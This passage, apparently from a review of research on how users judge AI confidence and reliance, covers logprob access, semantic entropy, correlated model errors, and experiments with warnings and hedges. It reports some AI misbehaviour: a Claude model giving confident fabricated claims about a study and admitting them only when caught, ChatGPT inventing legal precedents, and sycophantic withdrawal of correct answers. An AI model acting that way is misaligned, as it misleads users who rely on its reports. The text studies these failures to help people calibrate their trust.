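A user would need about 250 answers to detect a five-point gap between 90% and 85%. The participants with the overconfident AI had ten answers, but would have needed about 109 to tell 70% accuracy from 80%.

Large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are much easier to find, so a careful user can discover that a model is badly overconfident. If a model states 98% confidence and is right 82% of the time, like the one that advised the traveller about her visa, an exact calculation shows that checking 16 answers is enough to detect the gap. A model that was 98% accurate would seldom make two or more mistakes in 16 answers, but this one usually would.

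Even after learning that 98% is too high, the traveller has to find out whether the model's accuracy is below 90%, her threshold for following the advice. To distinguish 82% accuracy from 90%, she would need about 105 answers, all of them to visa questions or at least to questions of similar difficulty.

A record of a model's answers applies to one kind of question at one level of confidence. Testing three levels in five subjects would require 15 records of 69 answers each, or 1,035 answers in all. Pooling the subjects would save work but could hide that a model's 90% confidence is accurate for French grammar and far too high for tax law.

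The record also goes out of date when the model is replaced. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash to developers on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was automatically redirecting their requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who started 15 records at its release would have had to check more than 18 answers a day to finish them in those eight weeks. The old records would still be somewhat useful if the new model behaved like the old one, but the user would have to check more answers to find out whether it did.

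All of this assumes that the model states a percentage, which it seldom does in ordinary chats. A user would have to ask for one every time, and in the same words, because stated confidence changes with the wording of the request.

### Who can see the word probabilities

A model's internal confidence would spare people some of this work because it comes with each answer. Companies can give developers a model's token probabilities through a programming interface (API). Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google was offering them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform.

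Google has since withdrawn token probabilities, or "logprobs", from later models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests for logprobs had suddenly started returning an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug. A respondent who appeared to speak for Google replied that it was intended, and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The exchange did not cover Gemini 4.

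OpenAI restricts access to token probabilities by model. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow this, so they never provide the probabilities. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the model then answers without reasoning first. Developers who ran tests for the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the probability of each chosen token from the older models GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but they often got a server error when they also requested the most likely alternatives.

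Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for token probabilities as "ignored" and the field that would hold them as "always empty".

Chat app users get even less information. They see the answer and usually a general notice that the model can make mistakes. The notice is the same under every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. People can read the token probabilities of an open-weight model they run on their own computer, but few people who want advice about a rash or a lease will do that.

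Restoring users' access to a model's internal probabilities would be of limited help. Training often leaves these probabilities too high, so someone would still have to correct them against a record of how often the model was right. Also, when a model has reasoned for several hundred words and concluded that no visa is needed, the probability of the words "no visa needed" in its final answer will be close to 100%, because they only repeat that conclusion. Any doubt would have been in the choice between lines of reasoning, and to see it, a developer would have to run the whole process again and compare the results.

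### Reading the developer's report

Developers could do the record-keeping for all users, since they already test new models on thousands of questions with known answers. OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine later reports and found that none included calibration results, although all of them included results for dozens of ability and safety tests.

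The omission matters most for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose developers do not release their weights. Outside researchers can test the confidence these models state, but they mostly have to rely on the company's account of anything internal. The other six models (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3) have open weights, so outside researchers can measure both their stated and their internal confidence.

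Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, is among the newest models in the review, so the review can't show whether the reports on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 are any better. The hallucination rates that companies now advertise don't provide the missing information.

Even if every report included a calibration score, it would only partly help the traveller. She could not tell from an average error of 0.05 on a general knowledge test whether the model was too sure or too cautious on questions like hers. She would need the results broken down by subject and confidence level, so that she could look up, for example, travel rules at 98% confidence.

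### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the reply depends on both whether the model has any internal sign of doubt and whether it puts that doubt into words accurately. If the model says "95%" and its answer later proves false, the user can't tell which of the two went wrong. Asking in a new conversation helps, but models are still too confident.

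Challenging a doubtful answer has its own problems. Sánchez describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare his paper, gave him accurate tables and three false claims about how his study worked. The false claims sounded as confident as the tables. The model admitted the error ("The tables were real; the fabrications were mine") only after he noticed that its answers didn't fit together, distrusted its assurances and went back to the source documents.

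This is a single incident, and Sánchez was unusually able to catch the mistakes because he had designed the study. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would have had only the model's assurances. An admission of error isn't reliable evidence either, because a model that tends to agree with users may also withdraw a correct answer when they object.

### Asking several times

People can learn more by asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation. A model picks its words partly at random, so if it gives several answers a similar probability, they will tend to turn up on different attempts. People can therefore estimate the model's internal confidence without seeing its probabilities. This also works for models that reason before answering, since each attempt starts the reasoning again.

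Researchers group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with base models, and then measure how widely they are spread across the groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard grouping by meaning as a starting point for judging confidence in open-ended answers. In its simplest form it is

$$H = -\sum_{j} s_j \ln s_j$$

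where *s*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is zero. If eight agree and the other two agree with each other on something else, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A higher value means that the model is less sure.

Asking a model the same question ten times gives only a rough estimate of its confidence. A model that gives a particular answer 80% of the time in the long run will give it all ten times in about 11% of such trials, and the user will then think the model is more confident than it is. More attempts reduce this error, but each one takes time, and a developer pays for each. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns only one answer per request, so each attempt there needs a separate request.

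Asking a model the same question repeatedly will not reveal an error that it makes consistently. Agreement among the answers shows how likely the model is to give an answer, which can be far from how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose a country introduces a transit visa after a model's training data ends, and the model doesn't look up the current rule. If asked ten times, it will say each time that no visa is needed, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The same happens when a mistake is common in the training text, or when a model misreads a question the same way each time.

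Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement. If the traveller asks five times and gets two different answers, she knows that at least one is wrong and should call the consulate, which takes a few minutes. If all five agree, the answer is somewhat more likely to be right, but she can't tell by how much, and this check can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

### Asking a second model

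A model from another company might not share those errors. If two models made mistakes independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose each is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions like the traveller's. Both would be right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time. They would therefore agree 62.5% of the time and be right in 90% of those cases, which would just reach her threshold.

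Sánchez found that models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the document audit, he compared the results of the six companies' models when they had to search the full archive. He used the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two models' results are unrelated and 1 when they get exactly the same questions right and wrong. It averaged 0.43 across the 15 pairs of models. For 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong, at least four of the six were wrong.

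Both figures depend heavily on the grading. With the provisional rescoring, the average correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of widely failed questions to 14%. A fall would be expected if some of the shared failures were grading errors, since the grader's formatting errors could count against several models on the same question. Sánchez warns against treating either correlation as the true size of the effect, and 41 questions are too few to settle it. Part of the correlation may also come from some questions being harder for every model. The cause makes little difference to a person comparing two answers, because two models that fail on the same hard question still give false reassurance.

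In the traveller's calculation, where both models are still right 75% of the time, a correlation of φ adds 0.1875φ to the chance that both are right and the same amount to the chance that both are wrong.

| Correlation between the models | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 56.3% | 6.3% | 90% |
| 0.21 | 60.2% | 10.2% | 86% |
| 0.43 | 64.3% | 14.3% | 82% |

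A second model still helps, because answers the two models agree on are right more often than the 75% either achieves alone. But anyone who assumed the models' errors were independent would be overconfident by four to eight points, enough that an answer that seemed to be right at the traveller's threshold would actually be well below it. A second model helps more when questions have many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong may contradict each other, which shows that at least one is wrong. Sánchez's correlations are based only on whether each model was wrong, so they don't show how often both gave the same wrong answer.

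### Checking the answer itself

People don't need to know how sure a model is if they can find out whether it is right. A programmer can run the code. Someone who asks a model to calculate a loan repayment can redo the sum with a calculator, and someone who gets a list of court cases can look up whether they exist. In these cases the model does the harder work of producing the answer, and checking it takes little time or skill.

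Even when a model's answer is easy to check, the check can miss errors. A program may pass every test its author thought of and still fail on an unusual input. A court case the model cites may be real but not support the model's point, so a lawyer has to read the case as well as find it.

Checking a model's answer takes a lot of effort when the user has to repeat the work. Sánchez gives the example of a credit analyst who asks a model whether a fund may add to an investment. The answer depends on the version of the fund's rules in force on the day of the meeting, the clause that limits large holdings, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. If the model names its documents, the analyst can open them and see whether it misread one. But if the model used an old version of the rules, that document will still support its answer. To rule that out, the analyst has to search for a newer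 version, which is much of the job the model was supposed to do.

Other advice is hard to check because the reader lacks the necessary knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give wrong drug dosages as an example of errors that non-experts can't easily detect. A patient can ask a pharmacist, but that means waiting for the expert the model was meant to replace. Advice on whether to change careers may not prove right or wrong for years, if ever.

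The cost of a check determines whether confidence matters. Suppose a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth. A person who follows advice without checking expects to lose (1 − *p*)*C* from mistakes, where *p* is again the probability that the advice is right and *C* the loss if it is wrong. Checking first avoids that loss, so it is worth doing when

$$k < (1-p)C$$

For the traveller, *k* is €50 and *C* is €900, so she should call the consulate unless the model is more than 94.4% likely to be right. If she could check the rule online in a minute, at a cost of €1, she should do so unless the model were more than 99.9% likely to be right. Hardly any advice is that reliable, so she could then ignore the model's confidence.

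When the check costs €50, the right choice depends on whether the model's accuracy on her question is above or below 94.4%, which is what all the other checks were meant to find out. Checking the answer can replace knowing the model's confidence only when the check costs little compared with the harm a mistake would do. Otherwise, people need to know how reliable the advice is before they can decide whether to check it.

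## Why users cannot tell whether their own reliance is right

People who can't check a model's confidence might still learn from experience when to follow its advice, but they would need to know how well their past choices turned out. The fourth premise is that they can't find this out. To judge their own reliance, people have to fill in all four cells of the table of followed and overridden advice. They know which advice they followed, but to put each choice in the right row they also need ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards whether the advice was correct.

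In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge from photographs and technical details whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave its own verdict on each car. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants followed right advice on 54.2% of all trials and overrode it on 20.8%. They followed wrong advice on 15.3% and overrode it on 9.7%. Because they never learned the right answers, they could not check whether they had been right to follow or override the AI.

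| | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| **Advice was wrong** | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |
| **Total** | 69.5% | 30.5% | 100% |

Participants relied on the AI appropriately in 63.9% of trials, following correct advice in 54.2% and overriding wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have reached 75% by following all the advice, because they were right only about a third of the time when they overrode it.

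Participants could have counted only the totals in the bottom row. Even if they had also known that the AI was right 75% of the time, they could not have worked out the rest, because the same totals are consistent with appropriate reliance on anywhere from 44.5% of trials, if all the advice they overrode was right, to 94.5%, if they overrode every piece of wrong advice.

People may also not know how often they follow AI advice. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could choose AI help on each of four tasks. They used it significantly more often than people predicted they would, especially on the easy versions, where the researchers found no sign that it saved time or effort. Using AI is not the same as following its advice, but someone who misjudges how often they use AI probably has no accurate count of how often they follow its advice.

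### How following more can pass for judging better

If people follow an AI on a share *f* of two-option questions without regard to whether it is right, and the AI is right on a share *a*, their expected accuracy is

$$af + (1-a)(1-f) = (1-a) + (2a-1)f$$

With *a* = 0.75, this is 0.25 + 0.5*f*, so each extra percentage point of following adds half a percentage point of accuracy, even if users' judgement does not improve.

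Nearly all the improvement in the car experiment came from participants following the AI more often. Those who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed it 64.9% of the time and were right on 61.8% of trials. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. They followed the AI 74.1% of the time and were right on 66.9% of trials. Following the AI 9.2 percentage points more often would by itself have raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and accuracy actually rose by 5.1. The second group accepted more of the AI's right advice (77.4% instead of 67.8%) but caught fewer of its mistakes (35.4% instead of 43.8%).

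If the AI had been right on only 40% of the cars, the same increase in following its advice would have lowered accuracy by about two points, and participants could not have noticed the difference.

Some participants probably felt they had better reason to follow the AI. When participants could see that its photo verdict and technical verdict agreed, they followed correct advice more often and caught only 25% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% when the agreement was hidden. But the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

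### Learning from an assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether people can learn how much to rely on an AI. In its four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that participants got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

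The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table shows the share of people who then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and assistant | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
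|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference in the third experiment, 38% versus 48%, could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record much more often than the one with the bad record. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback made the difference, because it randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times with different students.

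In the third experiment, the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Everyone who followed it made a mistake, so the rate of over-reliance on this question is an error rate, not a success rate. It was 67% with feedback on a good record and 38% without feedback.

Those participants were sensible to defer to the assistant. Feedback on the first four questions showed that the assistant had been right every time, while they had confidently given wrong first answers to two. The strategy failed because the researchers had arranged for a reliable assistant to become unreliable. Participants could learn from the feedback how accurate the assistant had been, but not whether its next answer was right.

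Some participants noticed that an assistant was bad and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, people rated the reliability of the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice on the last question, which they had felt unsure about. In the second, participants without feedback correctly estimated that the assistant with the good record had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they relied on it no more than on the others.

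Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but the assistants persuaded them just as often as those who rated themselves lower. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Human advisers and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, all participants received feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, but the researchers didn't tell them which. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The gap appeared at the first disagreement, when 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to a person's, so people did not need to see the AI do well before deferring to it more. A good record rather than a mixed one raised agreement with the AI from 55% to 90% but hardly changed agreement with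 people.

This is better evidence that GPT-5 argued well than that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers often didn't know the answer they had to defend. Most participants who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a person did no better than chance at telling whether their adviser was human.

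Several features of the experiments probably made the assistants more persuasive than ordinary chatbots. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and a model that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully. Participants earned nothing for being right. They had only five short conversations in one sitting, and someone who uses a chatbot for months may notice signs of unreliability that these participants missed. The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback is therefore more certain than any of the percentages.

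### Two ways to measure reliance

Researchers who know the right answers can measure reliance more precisely than by counting how often people follow advice. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two ratios that use only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported one ratio and nine the other.

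$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to right advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept a right answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

People who switch on 70% of these occasions, whether the advice is right or wrong, get 70% on the first ratio and 30% on the second. If the two ratios add up to more than 100%, people are distinguishing right advice from wrong at least to some extent.

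Jones and colleagues do not report these ratios, but they can be read directly from the results because the adviser always disagreed on the last of the two-option questions. In the first and fourth experiments, the adviser was right about half the time.

| Adviser | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, experiment 1 | 76% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-5, experiment 4 | 78% | 37% | 58% |
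| Another person, experiment 4 | 65% | 67% | 66% |

With GPT-4.5, the ratios add up to 94%, so participants showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong on questions they were unsure about. People with human advisers followed less advice than those with GPT-5 and ended up right more often. They may also have been better at telling right advice from wrong, since the human advisers were bad at defending false answers, especially when the advisers had chosen the right answer themselves. But the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.27).

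Both ratios count every wrong outcome as a mistake, even when nobody could have known better. The framework by Guo and colleagues instead compares people with the best policy for someone who knows the probabilities. In the earlier example of ten disputed questions, the best policy was to follow the model only on the six where it was 90% likely to be right, which gives 8.4 right answers on average. Even this policy scores only 84% and 83% on Schemmer's ratios, because the source more likely to be right is sometimes wrong.

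Now suppose the person follows the model on eight questions, four of the six where it is stronger and all four where it is weaker. They get 4.8 right on average. The best they could do while following it eight times is 7.4, by following it on all six of its stronger questions and two of the others. The framework divides the shortfall of 3.6 accordingly:

$$\underbrace{8.4-7.4}_{\text{following too often}} + \underbrace{7.4-4.8}_{\text{following on the wrong questions}} = 1.0 + 2.6$$

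By following advice to "trust AI less", a person could recover at most the first 1.0. To recover the rest, they would have to learn which questions the model is good at.

Ordinary users cannot calculate either measure. Schemmer's ratios require an answer that the user formed before seeing the advice, and people who ask a chatbot often have none. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers avoided this problem by making participants answer first. Guo's framework also requires the probability that each source is right, which is what the user is trying to find out.

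### How well people judge their own performance

Without exact measures, people have to rely on their own sense of how well they are doing with AI, and that sense can be wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The published version, summarised in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), added a second study with 452 people. Participants in the first study scored about three points above the norm for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI help, that pattern mostly disappeared, and strong performers misjudged themselves too.

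People tend to rate themselves too highly even without AI, so the overestimate alone does not show that AI made them worse at judging themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared people who had worked with and without AI and found no such harm. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points, and those who had used ordinary AI help underestimated theirs by 0.53 points. The differences across all five groups in the experiment could be due to chance. Participants' confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it.

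The two sets of results are compatible. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to judge work they had done with AI, some of which was the AI's, while *Designing Against Deskilling* asked for a prediction about a later test. People may have a fair idea of what they can do and still misjudge how much an AI's contribution is worth.

Other experiments suggest that people can become more confident after consulting an AI model without becoming more accurate. On the last question in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants' average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Marcoccia and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy among people who had AI advice on questions about films.

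Part of the reason may be that an AI's confidence influences how confident its users feel. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved. Feedback during the task weakened the effect but did not remove it. When people use their own certainty to judge whether they were right to follow the AI, that certainty may therefore come partly from the AI.

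People who misjudge their own ability can also rely too little on AI. Koch cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

### Why everyday use gives poor feedback

The fourth premise is false for some tasks. If a model's code doesn't work, a programmer who runs it often finds out within seconds, and someone who follows directions to a shop soon learns whether it is there. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted their reliance after only four outcomes, so people can learn quickly when feedback is quick and clear.

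Jones and colleagues point out that much of the advice people ask for lacks such feedback. Financial, dietary and career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. Whether a job application succeeds depends on the other applicants as well as on the letter a model helped write, so a rejection is weak evidence that the letter was bad. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

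People also find out less often whether advice they rejected was right. If the traveller follows the model's advice not to buy a transit visa, she finds out at the airport whether it was right. If she buys the visa anyway and boards without trouble, she will probably never learn whether she wasted €100 or saved €900. She may therefore learn only about the advice she follows, and could rely on the model too little for years without noticing.

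Even with complete feedback, users would take a long time to notice a bad habit. Participants in the car experiment were right only 32% of the time when they overrode the AI. By the formula used earlier to test a model's confidence, a person with that record would need to see the outcomes of about 46 overrides to find out that they were right less than half the time. At the participants' rate of overriding, that would mean judging about 150 cars, and each participant judged only 16.

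Rare errors are even harder to learn from. Suppose an AI tool invents one in 200 legal citations, and a lawyer uses it to cite ten cases in each brief without checking any of them. The chance that the first ten briefs contain no invented case is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. Each clean brief makes checking seem less worthwhile. But if an invented case costs the lawyer $5,000, checking a citation is worth up to 0.005 × $5,000 = $25, before counting any damage to the lawyer's reputation or the client's case. The lawyer was relying on the tool too much from the first brief, but will probably see no sign of it until after the tenth.

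### When feedback arrives as a sanction

Many lawyers have learned from a judge that citations in their filings were invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined a passenger's lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 for citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. According to Vaquill AI, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

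Charlotin's count can't show how often lawyers who rely on AI go wrong, because nobody knows how many filings contain sound AI research. It also misses errors that no one caught. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and leaves out mere allegations.

Lawyers who cite a case without looking it up may not learn until much later whether it is real. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge issued $3,000 sanctions over invented authorities in a brief from the year before. An opponent may also be the one who finds the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

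Winning or losing a case doesn't reliably show a lawyer whether the AI's research was good. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). If neither the opponent nor the judge notices an invented case, the lawyer may take the win as evidence that the research was sound.

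Sanctions also give lawyers feedback on only one of the four cells, the one where they follow wrong advice. No judge fines a lawyer for rejecting a genuine precedent that an AI found. A lawyer who stops using AI after a fine avoids repeating the mistake, but may never learn of the useful cases that a properly checked AI search would have found.

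## What warnings, uncertainty displays and explanations do to reliance

People can rarely check whether a model's confidence is justified or how well following its advice has worked for them, so designers have tried to help by changing how answers are presented. They can add a warning, mark doubtful words, hedge the answer, explain it, link to sources, or make people think about the question before they see the answer.

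A warning, uncertainty display or explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

### Three remedies in one experiment

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies on 400 people in the United States. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right half the time on the logic questions. Its estimates for the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

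A control group saw plain advice, with an answer and a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it because the model might not know the whole context. For a third group, the researchers coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below 37%, and pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw advice that implied its answer without stating it. On the logic questions, the advice gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars it left out the last step of the calculation.

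The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Switching from one wrong answer to another counts as following wrong advice.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three remedies, though the disclaimer's effect was only borderline significant. With highlighting, they also seemed to follow right advice less often, so the difference between how often they followed right and wrong advice hardly grew.

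Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04), and the evidence for it is weak. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, nine of them on the jars, without adjusting for how many they made, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The ratio also favours caution. Someone who followed 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice would score 2.0 despite rejecting most of the right advice.

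No remedy improved the ratio for the jar estimates. When the advice left out the last step of the calculation, people moved towards an unhelpful estimate 57% of the time instead of 85%, but they also moved towards a helpful one less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%. Some people probably ignored the advice because finishing the calculation was too much trouble.

None of the remedies made people significantly more accurate than the control group. On the logic questions, participants as a whole were right 36% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 46% after. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

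On these questions, people's confidence rose more after they had made the wrong choice about the advice than after the right one. When each group was considered separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting, although that group rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. The disclaimer had a better effect, since people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

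GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the researchers controlled how often its advice was right, so its age matters mainly because a newer model might argue more persuasively.

### Standing warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that bear on chatbots run by organisations for their customers, patients or staff. General warnings cost developers nothing and take almost no time to read, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies considered. In one trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice.

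The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, because a warning can affect scepticism without affecting checking or reliance. In another of the studies, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims it had made.

At best, a standing warning can make people read every answer more carefully. Bo and colleagues showed people their disclaimer only four times, and they caution that users may learn to ignore it over months of use. More specific warnings have problems too. When Li and colleagues correctly told people that an AI was overconfident, people rejected more of its right answers.

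Organisations may post warnings mainly to reduce their liability, but warnings appear to offer limited protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. They also note that an organisation's advertising may encourage the trust that its disclaimer is meant to reduce.

### Marking the doubtful parts

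Highlighting could help where a standing warning can't, because it differs from answer to answer and shows people where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the argument, or words shaded darker red the less probable they were.

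People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty display. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less themselves, as if the scores made it unnecessary. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

Bo and colleagues found that highlighting made people follow less advice, the opposite of what Villavicencio and colleagues found. This may be because participants in the earlier experiment had already committed to an answer, while those in the later one had not. Shading a few words may also make the rest look verified. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

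Word probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, which is a more basic problem. If a model is equally likely to write "usually", "often" or "typically", each word gets a probability of about 33%, and Bo and colleagues' rule would colour it red even though the model would state the same fact whichever word it chose. The rule would also leave a wrong dose unmarked if the model gave it a high probability.

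### Hedging the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether the wording of a hedge matters. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight questions correctly. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems").

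| | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and made their answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them significant. People's confidence in their own final answers hardly differed between the groups. People without AI were right most often, because the AI was wrong on half the questions and because they searched the web 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people whose AI never hedged.

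The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. First-person hedges still helped people catch mistakes, probably by prompting them to check. People in the first-person group did their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

Such prompts also make people reject some right answers. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and when it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the answers it hedges, the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is

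$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

which is above zero only when *a* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges the same calculation gives 57%. These cut-offs are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. But they show why a developer can't simply make a model hedge everything. If 90% of the hedged answers were right, first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy by almost two points.

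The cut-off depends on the stakes. If following a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, as with the traveller's visa, first-person hedges are worthwhile up to an accuracy of about 96%. A model can put hedges where they help only if it can detect which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers may still hesitate, because people were less willing to use the search engine that hedged in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the one that never hedged).

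### Making people think first

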